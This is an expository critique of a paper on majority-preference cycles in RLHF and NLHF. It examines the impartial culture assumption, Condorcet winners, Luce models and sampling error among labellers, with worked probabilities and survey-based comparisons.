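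With three responses, the best single ranking disagrees with people's own rankings on an average of 1.5 pairs in both populations. Adding a second ranking reduces this to zero in the two-camp population, because each camp gets its own ranking, so the index is 1. In the uniform population, it reduces the average only to 2/3, so the index is about 0.56. The gap between the indices widens with more responses. Faliszewski and colleagues calculate an index of 0.232 for a uniform population with eight options and 0.024 with 500.

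Real populations could fall anywhere between these extremes. In the table, part of the population divides equally between the two camps and everyone else is spread evenly over all six rankings. Every pair still splits 50–50 in every row.

| Share of people in the two camps | Chance of a cycle with three labellers | Chance of a cycle in a very large group |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (IC) | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| 50% | 2.8% | 7.2% |
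| 80% | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Tsetlin and colleagues note that cycles can be arbitrarily rare even when every pair is tied in the population. Two comparisons from each labeller would be enough to reveal the camps. In the camps, everyone who prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ also prefers $y_2$ to $y_3$, whereas under IC only a third of those who prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ do.

A departure from uniformity can also make cycles more common. Sauermann considers a population divided equally among n rankings, each formed by moving the top response of the previous one to the bottom. Every response appears in each position equally often, so the population as a whole does not favour any of them. Yet $y_1$ is above $y_2$ in all but one of the rankings. With three responses, these are the rankings in the three-labeller paradox, and three people drawn at random from the population form a cycle 22 percent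 of the time, four times as often as under IC.

"Diverse" therefore needs a definition. *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (2026), which studies ballots on which voters mark every candidate they approve of, treats an election as diverse if its votes tend to differ from one another and also cover the space of possible votes. Differences in age and culture are a reason to expect votes to differ, but not to expect them to cover every possibility evenly. If background strongly affects preferences, voters are more likely to form several distinct camps, which Faliszewski and colleagues call fragmentation.

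### The argument from ignorance

Another argument for IC does not depend on labellers being diverse. A researcher who knows nothing about a set of n responses has no reason to expect a labeller to choose one order rather than another, and might therefore give every ranking the same probability, 1/n!.

This may be a sensible way to describe what the researcher expects from one labeller, but it does not imply that labellers are independent. Suppose every labeller recognises the same order of quality among the responses, but the researcher does not know that order. One labeller's ranking then reveals everybody else's, and no cycle can occur.

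The same problem arises when labellers recognise the order only some of the time. Suppose each labeller ranks three responses, independently following the hidden order with probability one half and otherwise picking a ranking at random. To the researcher, each labeller is still equally likely to hold any of the six rankings. But after seeing one labeller's ranking, the researcher should expect the next labeller to hold the same one with probability 37.5 percent, compared with 16.7 percent under IC. Three labellers form a cycle 2.8 percent of the time, half the IC figure. In a large group, the probability of a cycle falls towards zero, because for each pair of responses, three quarters of the population prefer the one ranked higher in the hidden order.

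The researcher could instead represent ignorance about the population by treating every possible set of shares for the n! rankings as equally likely, which gives the impartial anonymous culture (IAC). With enough responses, IAC and IC give almost the same results, so ignorance may seem to justify IC after all.

But treating all sets of shares as equally likely is a much stronger assumption than it appears. Write N for the number of rankings, n!. The share of people who prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ then has a mean of one half and a standard deviation of

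$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{N+1}}.$$

For three responses, the share of the population that prefers one given response to another has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, so the researcher allows for quite lopsided preferences. For nine, the standard deviation is 0.08 percentage points, so the researcher is practically certain, before asking anybody, that the population splits almost exactly in half on any given pair. A person who really knew nothing about the responses would have to allow for the possibility that one was much better than another.

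### Four kinds of prompt

How badly uniformity fails depends on the prompt and on the responses in the set.

Suppose a prompt asks what year Netflix was founded, and two of the four responses are correct. Labellers who check the answer will rank both correct responses above both wrong ones, which leaves only 4 of the 24 possible rankings. Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* that the Mallows model is a natural choice when voters are sources of information about an objective order. In that model, one central ranking is the most likely, and others become less likely the further they are from it. Labellers might differ about the tone or length of the two correct responses, but that is a small part of the ranking.

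A request for a poem is probably the best case for IC, since people's tastes differ and several poems may be equally good. But tastes have structure. Suppose two of four poems rhyme and two don't. Half the population ranks both rhyming poems first, the other half ranks both unrhymed poems first, and preferences within each style split evenly and independently. All six pairs then divide 50–50, but only eight of the 24 possible rankings occur, all equally often.

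An odd number of labellers drawn from this population cannot produce a cycle. Any three of the poems include two of the same style, and each labeller ranks the third poem either above both or below both. The majority therefore does the same, so the three poems cannot form a cycle. A cycle of all four is also impossible, because Liu and colleagues prove in the revised text that any longer cycle implies a cycle of three among the same responses. Under IC, a large group would have about a 26 percent chance of a cycle among four responses. IC holds only if liking one rhyming poem does not make a person more likely to enjoy the other.

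Suppose a user asks a contested moral question, such as when assisted dying should be legal, and the three responses argue for any adult who wants it, only for people who are terminally ill, and never. Someone who favours either extreme will probably rank the middle position second. Voting theorists call a ranking single-peaked if the person's approval falls as positions move away from their favourite along a line. Four of the six possible rankings are single-peaked. The other two put the middle position last, and a cycle among three labellers requires one of them to rank it last.

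In a 1969 simulation study, Niemi found that a group is more likely to have a consistent order of preference when more of its members have single-peaked rankings (reported in Feld and Grofman, 1986, *Partial single-peakedness*). For example, if 90 percent of people are spread evenly over the four single-peaked rankings of three responses and 10 percent over the other two, the majority preferences of three labellers form a cycle 3.0 percent of the time, compared with 5.6 percent under IC. With nine positions along a line, only 256 of the 362,880 possible rankings are single-peaked.

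LLM responses to a moral question may also differ in tone, in how much uncertainty they express, or in whether they take a position at all. They then can't be arranged along a single line, and majority cycles become easier to produce. But deep moral disagreement usually involves recognisable positions, so the prompts that divide people most may be among the least likely to produce uniform rankings.

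If one of nine responses is incoherent and everybody ranks it last, eight ninths of the possible rankings never occur. This violates the impartial culture assumption but has little effect on cycles. The other eight responses may still satisfy the assumption, in which case they form cycles as often as they would without the incoherent response.

Near-duplicate responses are a bigger problem for the argument. Suppose the nine responses consist of three groups of three, and the responses in each group say almost the same thing. If every labeller keeps each group together, only 1,296 rankings remain, or 0.36 percent of the total. Of the 84 ways to choose three of the nine responses, 54 take two from one group and one from another. These cannot form a cycle, for the same reason that the poems cannot. Another three take all three responses from one group. These could form a cycle, but it would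 hardly matter which of the three responses a user received.

### Uniformity with more responses

Liu and colleagues' theorems are most informative when there are many responses, but the case for uniformity weakens as responses are added. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, while 14 can be ranked in about 87 billion, roughly ten for every person alive. Most of those rankings must be held by nobody, so IC cannot literally describe how common each ranking is. It can still model how a random person's ranking arises, just as a fair shuffle can describe a deck of cards even though most of the possible orders will never occur.

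The requirements for pairs are harder to meet. For IC to hold, the population must split evenly on three pairs when there are three responses, 36 pairs when there are nine, and 4,950 when there are 100. Each new response has to be as appealing on average as the others, and no more similar to one of them than to another. A developer who keeps sampling from the same LLM is likely to get paraphrases and the occasional failure. If two percent of responses have an obvious defect, a set of nine has an 83 percent chance of containing none, but a set of 100 has a 13 percent chance.

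The best reply is that a cycle needs only three responses, so IC does not have to hold for the whole set. If ten responses out of 100 satisfy it, cycles are at least as likely in the full set as among those ten alone. A defender could therefore claim only that a large set of responses to a subjective prompt usually contains a sizeable subset whose rankings are almost uniformly distributed.

This is more plausible, but people's varied backgrounds do not establish it either. If the responses fall into clusters by style or moral position, the subset might contain one response from each cluster. It then can't be larger than the number of clusters, and sampling more responses of the same kinds does not enlarge it. The subset might instead come from a single cluster, where people's preferences could well be closer to uniform. But those responses are also the most alike, so it matters less which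 one the model gives.

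## What the assumption implies for reward models and output diversity

Liu and colleagues prove that if IC holds for a prompt, then as the number of responses grows, it becomes almost certain that no reward model can match all the majority preferences and that no single response beats all the others. They cite the first result as a reason to train on pairwise preferences instead of using a reward model, and the second as a reason to expect more varied output from NLHF than from RLHF. Both results concern majorities in a sample, since under IC the population splits evenly on every pair.

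### Which majorities a reward model can match

The three-labeller paradox shows that no reward model can match every majority preference when those preferences form a cycle. Conversely, Theorem 2.1 shows that if there are no ties and no cycle, some reward model matches every majority preference.

We can construct such a model by starting with any response and repeatedly moving to one that a majority prefers to the current one. Without a cycle, this process never returns to an earlier response, so it must stop at a response that no other beats. Because there are no ties, that response beats all the others, which makes it the Condorcet winning response. We give it the highest score, set it aside, and repeat the procedure with the rest, giving the next winner the next-highest score. The majority's choice then has the higher score in every pair.

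The same walk shows that if no response is a Condorcet winner, there must be a cycle. A cycle can also occur among responses that all lose to a Condorcet winner, so a cycle is at least as likely as the absence of a winner, and often much more likely.

Theorem 2.1 requires only that the scores come in the right order. This makes the impossibility result strong, because a cycle rules out even a correct ordering. The possibility result is rather weak, because a suitable reward exists when there is no cycle, but a developer who fits a Bradley–Terry model may not find it.

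The first preprint's formal definition requires a majority to prefer any response that scores higher than another, but by a slip it omits the converse, that a response preferred by a majority must score higher. A reward model that gives every response the same score would then "capture" any preferences, including a cycle. The surrounding text makes the intended condition clear, and the theorem is correct under that condition.

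### Cycles among many responses

Theorem 2.2 concerns how often cycles occur. Under IC, with at least three labellers and at least three responses,

$$P(\text{cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants that do not depend on the number of labellers or responses. The chance that some reward model can match every majority therefore shrinks at least exponentially as n grows.

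For an odd number of labellers, the proof is short. Divide the responses into ⌊n/3⌋ separate groups of three, leaving out one or two responses if necessary. IC is equivalent to each labeller drawing an independent random score for every response. Two groups with no response in common depend on different scores, so whether one group forms a cycle has no bearing on whether the other does. Each group forms a cycle with probability 1/18 if there are three labellers, and with a higher probability if there is any larger odd number. Hence

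$$P(\text{cycle}) \ge 1 - \left(\frac{17}{18}\right)^{\lfloor n/3 \rfloor}.$$

The bound is about 44 percent for 30 responses and 99.7 percent for 300. In the theorem's notation, $c_1 \approx 1.04$ and $c_2 \approx 0.019$ are enough for every odd number of labellers.

In the revised text, Liu and colleagues use the fraction 17/18 only for three labellers. For five or more, they use the central limit theorem to prove that a suitable constant exists, without calculating it. Four labellers need a separate argument because they can never produce a cycle of three responses. A majority of four is three, so such a cycle would need nine supporting votes, and four labellers with consistent rankings can supply at most eight. A cycle of four responses needs twelve votes, which is the most they can supply. Any given four responses form such a cycle with probability 1/2,304, so the proof guarantees only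 a 3 percent chance of a cycle among 300 responses.

The true probabilities are higher because the proof uses only a small fraction of the triples that could form a cycle. For thirty responses, it uses ten of the 4,060 triples. With three labellers, about 226 of the 4,060 form a cycle on average.

That average also helps explain the theorem. A randomly chosen triple has a 5.6 percent chance of forming a cycle, however many responses there are. As n grows, a cycle becomes more likely only because there are more triples, and a single cycle is enough for a reward model to fail the test.

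### The chance of a winning response

The probability of a Condorcet winning response needs its own calculation. Take three labellers and one particular response, $y_1$. For labeller j, let $u_j$ be the probability that a rival's random score is higher than the score of $y_1$. Under IC, $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A rival beats $y_1$ if at least two labellers place it higher, which has probability

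$$q = u_1u_2 + u_1u_3 + u_2u_3 - 2u_1u_2u_3.$$

Once we fix the three values of $u_j$, the rivals are independent of one another, so $y_1$ beats all n − 1 of them with probability $(1-q)^{n-1}$. Every response has the same chance of winning, and at most one can win, so the probability that a winner exists is

$$n\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 (1-q)^{n-1}\,du_1\,du_2\,du_3.$$

The table compares the resulting probabilities with the bound on cycles.

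| Responses, ranked by three labellers | Chance of a cycle is at least (from separate triples) | Chance of no winning response |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 9 | 16% | 30% |
| 30 | 44% | 56% |
| 100 | 85% | 74% |
| 300 | 99.7% | 85% |

A profile with no winner must contain a cycle, so the last column is also a lower bound on the chance of a cycle, and for nine or 30 responses it is the tighter of the two bounds. With 300 responses, a cycle is practically certain, but about one profile in seven still has a response that beats the other 299.

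Theorists worked on this probability for about fifty years. Garman and Kamien, in 1968, and DeMeyer and Plott calculated it for small numbers of voters and alternatives, and conjectured that it falls to zero as the number of alternatives grows. Robert May proved the conjecture in 1971 and found how fast the probability falls with three voters. For a larger fixed number of voters, even the order of magnitude remained unknown until 2022, when Sauermann determined it for every odd number. With 2k − 1 labellers, the probability of a winner is approximately

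$$C_k \, n^{-(k-1)/k},$$

where $C_k$ is a constant that she expresses as an integral. For three labellers, k is 2 and the constant is $\pi^{3/2}/2$, or about 2.78.

A rough argument explains the exponent. A rival beats $y_1$ if at least k of the 2k − 1 labellers rank it higher. If every labeller has $y_1$ in the top fraction u of their ranking, a given rival beats it with probability roughly $u^k$, so $y_1$ has a reasonable chance of beating all n rivals only if u is about $n^{-1/k}$ or smaller. The probability that all 2k − 1 labellers rank it that high is about $n^{-(2k-1)/k}$. Any of the n responses could be the winner, so multiplying by n gives Sauermann's exponent.

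With three labellers and 100 responses, for example, a winner typically has to be in every labeller's top ten. Any particular response has a one in a thousand chance of this, so the chance that at least one response manages it is about one in ten. The actual chance of a winner is 26 percent, partly because very high rankings from two labellers can make up for a lower one from the third.

Liu and colleagues write the rate as

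$$n^{1 - m/\lceil m/2 \rceil},$$

which agrees with Sauermann's for odd m and also covers even m. The exponent is −1/2 for three labellers, −2/3 for five and −3/4 for seven. If there are already many responses, having a hundred times as many cuts the chance of a winner to about 10 percent of its former value with three labellers, 4.6 percent with five and 3.2 percent with seven. For an even number of labellers, the exponent is −1, because a tie with any rival is enough to prevent a response from winning.

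In their first preprint, Liu and colleagues present this rate as an improvement on May's, although Sauermann had already found it for odd numbers of labellers. The revised version cites her paper and includes a simulation with three to six labellers and 100 to 400 responses, for which they generated a million profiles per setting. The estimates for impartial culture match the predicted rate.

An asymptotic rate can be inaccurate for small cases. For three labellers and nine responses, the formula $2.78/\sqrt{n}$ gives a 93 percent chance of a winner, while the exact figure is 70 percent. The explicit upper bound in the first preprint is far looser. It contains the sixth power of a logarithm, so for three labellers it falls below 100 percent only when there are more than $10^{21}$ responses.

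Nor is IC the distribution that makes winners rarest. Sauermann proves that winners are rarest in her example of a population divided equally among n rotated versions of one ranking. With three labellers, the chance of a winner is then

$$\frac{3n-2}{n^2},$$

or 3 percent for 100 responses, compared with 26 percent under IC.

### Why NLHF mixes responses

Both players in the NLHF game have the same choices, and their win rates add up to one, so each can get a win rate of at least one half by copying the other's policy. A policy cannot be part of an equilibrium if some response beats it more than half the time, because the opponent would switch to that response.

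A policy can therefore safely give the same response every time only if no other response beats it. Without ties, such a response is the Condorcet winning response. Liu and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.1 that NLHF without regularisation has a pure-strategy equilibrium if and only if such a response exists, and that this equilibrium is then unique. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper proved a similar result, without the uniqueness, for symmetric zero-sum games in 2012.

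When there is no winning response, the policy has to mix at least three responses. Two are not enough, because a majority prefers one of them to the other. An opponent who always gave the preferred one would tie when the policy gave it too, and win more than half the time when the policy gave the other.

Theorem 3.1 and the winner rates together imply that under IC, unregularised NLHF almost always gives more than one response once there are enough to choose from. This follows directly for an odd number of labellers, but not for an even number, because Theorem 3.1 assumes that no pair of responses ties. Liu and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that exact ties are very unlikely in a large population and that a more precise comparison could always break them. But under IC, four labellers split evenly on any given pair 37.5 percent of the time.

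Ties matter because a response that ties with some rivals and beats the rest is not a Condorcet winner, yet a policy can give it every time without losing. With four labellers, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as 1/n, but the expected number of responses that no rival beats falls much more slowly, as $n^{-1/3}$. The first preprint's corollary, which covers all numbers of labellers from three upwards, therefore overstates how quickly mixing becomes necessary for even numbers of labellers.

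A mixture need not include every response with substantial support. Liu and colleagues prove in the first preprint that all the responses in an equilibrium belong to the smallest group whose members each beat everything outside it. They call this the Condorcet winning set. But an equilibrium can leave out some of the set. Suppose three labellers have these rankings:

- $y_1 \succ y_2 \succ y_4 \succ y_3$
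- $y_2 \succ y_3 \succ y_4 \succ y_1$
- $y_3 \succ y_4 \succ y_1 \succ y_2$

These produce the majority preferences in one of the preprint's examples. All four responses form a cycle, in which each beats the next and $y_4$ beats $y_1$. The only equilibrium gives $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ a third of the time each and never gives $y_4$, even though two of the three labellers prefer $y_4$ to $y_1$.

In the revised text, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria can overlook some preferences in this way and call for better methods. They also conjecture that, under IC, the winning set contains every response with probability approaching one. Proving this would not show that an equilibrium uses every response, or even most of them.

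### RLHF and NLHF compared

Fully optimised RLHF collapses to one response whatever the labellers' rankings are, unless several responses tie for the highest score, so the RLHF side of the comparison does not depend on IC. In the first preprint, Liu and colleagues distinguish four situations, assuming no ties and a policy that can put all its probability on one response.

| Majority preferences | RLHF | NLHF |
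|---|---|---|
| The Bradley–Terry model fits exactly | Always gives the winning response | Always gives the winning response |
| There is no cycle, but the Bradley–Terry model does not fit | Always gives one response, which may not be the winning one | Always gives the winning response |
| There is a cycle and a winning response | Always gives one response, which may not be the winning one | Always gives the winning response |
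| There is a cycle and no winning response | Always gives one response | Gives a mixture of at least three |

NLHF produces more varied output than RLHF only in the last row. In the two middle rows, its advantage is that it reliably finds the Condorcet winning response.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this advantage with five labellers. Two rank three responses $y_1 \succ y_2 \succ y_3$, and the other three rank them $y_3 \succ y_1 \succ y_2$. A majority of three to two prefers $y_3$ to each of the others, so NLHF always gives $y_3$. But $y_1$ has a better average position, 1.6 compared with 1.8 for $y_3$. If all pairs appear equally often in the data, the Bradley–Terry fit gives $y_1$ the highest score, and RLHF always gives $y_1$.

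Whether this counts against RLHF depends on what the developer wants. Every labeller ranks $y_1$ first or second, while two of the five rank $y_3$ last. A developer who believes the majority should decide will choose $y_3$, but one who wants to avoid answers that many people dislike could reasonably choose $y_1$.

The example also shows how little NLHF protects minorities when there is a winning response. Two fifths of the labellers prefer both alternatives to $y_3$, and the policy never gives them either one. A 51 percent majority would have the same effect. Liu and colleagues conclude in the first preprint that NLHF is fairer than RLHF because the situation in the last row becomes almost certain under IC. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on IC, whereas Theorem 3.1 makes no assumption about how rankings are distributed.

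Even in the last row, a varied policy does not match responses to the people who want them. In the three-labeller paradox, the NLHF policy gives each labeller their first, second and third choice equally often. A policy that always gives $y_1$ gives one labeller their first choice, another their second and the other their third. The average rank is second under both policies, so the NLHF policy spreads the disappointment evenly, which may well be fairer, but does not reduce the total.

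The sharp contrast between one response and several also disappears once training includes regularisation, because RLHF then leaves some probability on every response the original model could give. Suppose the original model gives two responses equally often, and people prefer one of them by two to one. The tuned policy gives the preferred response twice as often as the other with $\tau = 1$, and 1,024 times as often with $\tau = 0.1$. Liu and colleagues mention in the revised text that RLHF with suitable regularisation can reproduce the Bradley–Terry probabilities.

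NLHF with a similar penalty also gives every response some probability, even when there is a Condorcet winning response. Theorem 3.1 does not address the practical question of how evenly each method spreads its probability. The first preprint includes an experiment with a regularised form of NLHF. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, won 60.55 percent of comparisons against its original version after training with the preprint's algorithm, but this win rate measures how much better the responses are, not how varied they are.

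### The results at realistic sizes

Requiring a reward model to match every majority preference is a strict standard, because a model that fails it can still match most of them. Suppose three labellers rank any number of responses under IC, and a reward model copies one labeller's order. The model disagrees with the majority on a pair only if both other labellers disagree with the copied one, which happens a quarter of the time. The copied order therefore matches 75 percent of the majority preferences on average, and the best possible order does at least as well. This holds even with so many responses that a cycle is almost certain. In the revised text, Liu and colleagues leave to future work the question of how closely a reward model can approximate the majority preferences.

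The cycle's position in the ranking also matters. If the only cycle among 300 responses involves the three worst, a developer who wants to produce the best response has no reason to care how a reward model orders those three.

This case arises fairly often under IC. When a large group ranks four responses, the majority preferences contain a cycle about 26 percent of the time, but they lack a winning response only 17.5 percent of the time. So in roughly a third of the profiles with a cycle, one response still beats each of the other three.

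A Condorcet winner is more likely to exist when labellers rank only a few responses. In simulations with 25 voters under IC, the share of elections without a Condorcet winner rises steadily with the number of candidates.

| Candidates | Elections without a winner |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8.4% |
| 4 | 16.6% |
| 5 | 24.2% |
| 7 | 35.7% |
| 10 | 47.5% |

OpenAI's labellers ranked sets of four to nine responses. For sets of these sizes, a winning response exists more often than not, even though the impartial culture assumption gives no response an advantage. With only three labellers, there is a winner 89 percent of the time for four responses and 70 percent for nine. Unregularised NLHF would then give a single response to most prompts, as RLHF does. If only one labeller ranks the responses to a prompt, there can be no cycle.

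A 30 percent chance that no response beats the other eight would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted to train a model to give the majority's choice, but it is a much weaker result than a probability approaching one.

Liu and colleagues justify letting n grow without limit on the grounds that an LLM can generate unlimited responses, while the number of labellers is finite. This is fair for the policy, which chooses from everything the model could write, not only the nine responses that somebody ranked. But the theorems then concern rankings that nobody has collected, over large sets of responses, for which uniformity is least plausible.

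In the revised text, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results often assume many responses and fully optimised training, whereas labellers usually rank only a few responses and developers stop training before it converges. They expect RLHF in practice to cause a partial loss of variety, not a complete collapse to one response. The size of that loss depends on the original model, the strength of the regularisation and the length of training, so developers would have to measure it for each model.

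## Whether the cycles survive more labellers or unequal responses

Under IC, exactly half the population prefers each response in any pair, so the population has no majority cycles. A Bradley–Terry reward model that gives every response the same score predicts these proportions exactly. But with enough responses, the majority preferences of almost any small sample of labellers will contain a cycle.

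### The sample and the population

In the revised text, Liu and colleagues define $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y')$ as the expected fraction of individuals who prefer $y$ to $y'$. Read literally, this is the population preference, and Theorem 2.2 would be false because a cycle would have probability zero under IC. The proofs instead use the fraction of the $m$ sampled labellers who prefer $y$, and the theorem is correct for that fraction. But they conclude from it that reward models cannot accurately capture human preferences, which is a claim about people in general.

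If a model's only users are the seven committee members who label its responses, a cycle in their preferences is a cycle in the preferences of the whole population. The developer of a general-purpose LLM instead uses labellers to estimate what millions of other people would prefer. NLHF's preference model likewise estimates what a randomly chosen person prefers.

When the input is population preferences, the contrast between RLHF and NLHF disappears under IC. Each response wins half of its comparisons against any other response, so any policy is an equilibrium of the NLHF game, including one that always gives the same response. In RLHF the reward is constant, which leaves only the penalty for moving away from the original model. For any positive $\tau$, the best policy is therefore the original model, with all its variety.

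The contrast between RLHF and NLHF returns if a developer trains on the majorities of a few labellers. A reward model fitted to those majorities will score some response highest by chance. Fully optimised RLHF will then give that response every time, while NLHF will usually randomise among several responses. This is a reasonable argument for NLHF when data are scarce, but NLHF would not raise the share of people who prefer the model's answers, because under IC every policy wins half of its comparisons in the population.

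The theorems could still apply to a real population, because it is finite and almost never splits exactly in half. If eight billion people each drew a ranking under IC, the typical margin on a pair would be about 90,000 votes, and such margins could form cycles. But the constant reward would be wrong about each pair by only about 0.0006 percentage points.

### The Luce model

In the revised text, Liu and colleagues add the Luce model to allow for responses that differ in popularity. IC is a special case of this model. Each response $y_i$ has a positive weight $\lambda_i$. A labeller picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second from the rest in the same way, and continues until every response is ranked. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the ranking $y_1 \succ y_2 \succ y_3$ has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3.

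To find the population preference for a pair, consider the moment when the labeller first picks either $y_i$ or $y_j$. Both are still available, so whatever else remains, the pick is $y_i$ with probability

$$P(y_i \succ y_j) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with reward $r(y_i) = \log \lambda_i$, so a reward model can fit any Luce population exactly. The majority always favours the response with the larger weight, so majority preferences never form a cycle.

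Samples from the same population can still be cyclic. For three labellers and three responses with weights $a$, $b$ and $c$, we can multiply the probabilities of the three rankings that make up a cycle, count the six ways to assign them to labellers, and do the same for the opposite cycle. The two directions turn out to be equally likely, and together they give

$$P(\text{cycle}) = \frac{12\,a^2b^2c^2}{(a+b+c)^3\,(a+b)(b+c)(c+a)}.$$

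With equal weights, 1 in 18 groups of three labellers produces a cycle. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the population prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ by 60 percent, $y_2$ to $y_3$ by 67 percent and $y_1$ to $y_3$ by 75 percent. Rewards of log 3, log 2 and 0 reproduce all three figures, but 1 in 30 groups of three labellers still produces a cycle.

Theorem 2.3 extends the exponential bound on cycles to Luce weights within a fixed range. Together with the Bradley–Terry identity, it implies that with enough responses, a population that a reward model fits perfectly will almost always produce cyclic samples. This conclusion follows from the definitions, but Liu and colleagues do not draw it where they introduce the Luce model. They present Theorem 2.3 as further evidence that reward models fail.

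Theorem 3.4 and Corollary 3.7 in the revised text are compatible only because the corollary uses the majorities in the sample of labellers as the input to the game. According to the theorem, if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model without ties, RLHF and NLHF both always give the response with the highest reward. According to the corollary, if labellers follow a Luce model with bounded weights, NLHF almost always mixes responses once there are enough responses. Every Luce population follows the Bradley–Terry model, so the two results would otherwise conflict. If the weights all differ and the set of responses stays the same, adding labellers will eventually turn the NLHF mixture into a single response. The mixture therefore comes from having too few labellers to identify the most popular response.

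### How often a sample gets the majority wrong

The table shows how often the majority of a random sample agrees with the majority of the population on one pair of responses.

| Population preference | 3 labellers | 101 labellers | 1,001 labellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 57% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 67% | 74% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When the population is almost evenly split between two responses, the majority among three labellers is barely more informative than a coin toss. If the split is exactly even, the right result is a tie, which an odd number of labellers can never produce. *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule* (Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman, 2002) points out that this remains true of samples from the impartial culture even as their size goes to infinity.

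They argue that theorists should worry less about majority cycles and more about samples whose majorities are consistent but differ from the population's. A representative who follows such a sample will serve the wrong people. To compare the two risks, they took voters' rankings of three parties or candidates from election surveys in Germany, France and the United States, treated each survey as a population, and drew 10,000 random samples of each size from it.

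| Survey | Sample size | Sample finds the right winner | Sample finds the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1996 | 20 | about 86% | 58% |
| United States, 1996 | 101 | over 99% | 92% |
| Germany, 1976 | 3 | 46% | 11% |
| French communists, 1988 | 3 | over 99% | over 76% |

The German electorate was so closely divided that even samples of 2,000 voters picked the right winner only about 81 percent of the time. About 53 percent of the French communists had exactly the same ranking, so a sample of three nearly always picked the right winner. Cycles appeared in at most 2 percent of the samples in the table. In the German case, a sample of three voters was about 26 times as likely to pick the wrong winner as to produce a cycle.

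Regenwetter and colleagues studied three options at a time, which limits what their results imply about an LLM that could give hundreds of different responses. Cycles become more common as options are added, but so do pairs on which the sample majority differs from the population majority. If the population has no cycles, every cycle in an odd-sized sample must include at least one such pair, since the sample would otherwise reproduce the population's consistent order. Cycles in samples from a Luce population with unequal weights are therefore due to sampling error, and the usual way to reduce that error is to ask more people.

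### The classical criticism of IC

*Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles* (List, 2001) shows that with three options and enough voters, even the slightest systematic departure from impartial culture can make the cycles disappear.

His argument starts from a test for cycles that he credits to Nicholas Miller. A vote for a ranking cancels a vote for its reverse, because the two disagree on every pair of options. The six possible rankings of three options form three sets of opposite rankings, so at most three rankings have votes left after cancelling. A cycle occurs if and only if the remaining rankings are the three rotations of a single order, as in the three-labeller paradox, and each has less than half of the remaining votes.

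List then applies the test to the population. As the number of voters grows, the share of voters with each ranking approaches its share in the population. The probability of a cycle then falls to zero if the population's shares clearly fail the test, and rises to one if they clearly pass it, since the population itself is then cyclic. Populations of both kinds exist arbitrarily close to IC, so he calls IC an unstable limiting case.

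List considers a cycle probability of zero the more typical of the two outcomes, partly because its conditions are easier to meet and partly because researchers rarely observe cycles. A short calculation supports him. If a slight departure from IC is equally likely to point in any direction, the population is cyclic with probability 8.77 percent. This matches the probability for a large sample from IC, because random sampling also pushes the shares away from equality equally in all directions. In the other 91 percent of cases, the probability of a cycle falls to zero as more labellers are added.

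Cycles may disappear only slowly as more labellers are added. In one of List's examples, four of the six rankings have a share of one sixth each, and the other two have 15.7 and 17.7 percent. Two of the options then tie, and both beat the third by 51 to 49. With three voters, a cycle occurs 5.5 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as under IC. With 40,000 voters, a cycle occurs less than 0.01 percent of the time.

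Tsetlin and colleagues go further and prove that IC is the worst case. Their theorem has three conditions:

- There are three candidates.
- The number of sampled voters goes to infinity.
- The population's weak majority preferences are transitive. That is, if at least as many people prefer $a$ to $b$ as the reverse, and likewise for $b$ and $c$, then the same holds for $a$ and $c$.

Voters may have tied preferences. Under these conditions, no population produces cycles more often than IC does, so the probability of a cycle is at most 8.77 percent. The proof first shows that this probability stays above zero as the number of voters grows only if the population splits evenly on all three pairs. It then shows that, among these populations, uniform strict rankings give the highest probability. Adding people who are indifferent between all three candidates does not change the probability.

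The third condition excludes populations that are already cyclic, such as one divided equally among the rotations of a single ranking. Large samples from these populations reproduce the cycle. For more than three candidates, Tsetlin and colleagues only conjecture that IC is the worst case. Their main reasons are that any cycle includes a cycle of three, that IC maximises the probability of a cycle in each group of three, and that relabelling the candidates should not change the answer.

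The second condition rules out the setting that Liu and colleagues study. With a fixed number of voters, samples from a population without cycles can produce them far more often than IC does. Tsetlin and colleagues give an example in which slightly over half the population ranks the candidates $a \succ b \succ c$ and the rest divide equally between $b \succ c \succ a$ and $c \succ a \succ b$. The population prefers $a$ to $b$ and $b$ to $c$ by about three to one, but prefers $a$ to $c$ only by a very small margin. In a moderately large sample, the first two majorities are almost certain to hold and the third is almost a coin toss, so a cycle appears nearly half the time. With three voters, a cycle appears about 19 percent of the time. The theorem therefore does not show that a handful of labellers will produce cycles less often than IC predicts.

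### Why bounded weights keep the cycles

In the revised text, Theorems 2.3, 3.2 and 3.3 respond to the charge that IC is too special. All three assume a fixed number of labellers and a Luce model whose weights lie between fixed limits $A$ and $B$. As the number of responses grows, cycles become almost certain, and the chance of a Condorcet winning response falls at the same rate as under IC, up to powers of $\log n$. Liu and colleagues emphasise this agreement, which was not obvious because Sauermann's earlier proof relied on all rankings being equally likely.

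For cycles, the proof again divides the responses into separate groups of three. By the definition of the Luce model, each ranking of three responses has probability at least $A^2/6B^2$. For any number of labellers from three upwards except four, some combination of their rankings produces a cycle, and that combination has probability at least

$$\left(\frac{A^2}{6B^2}\right)^m.$$

The rest of the argument is the same as under IC, including the groups of four responses for four labellers.

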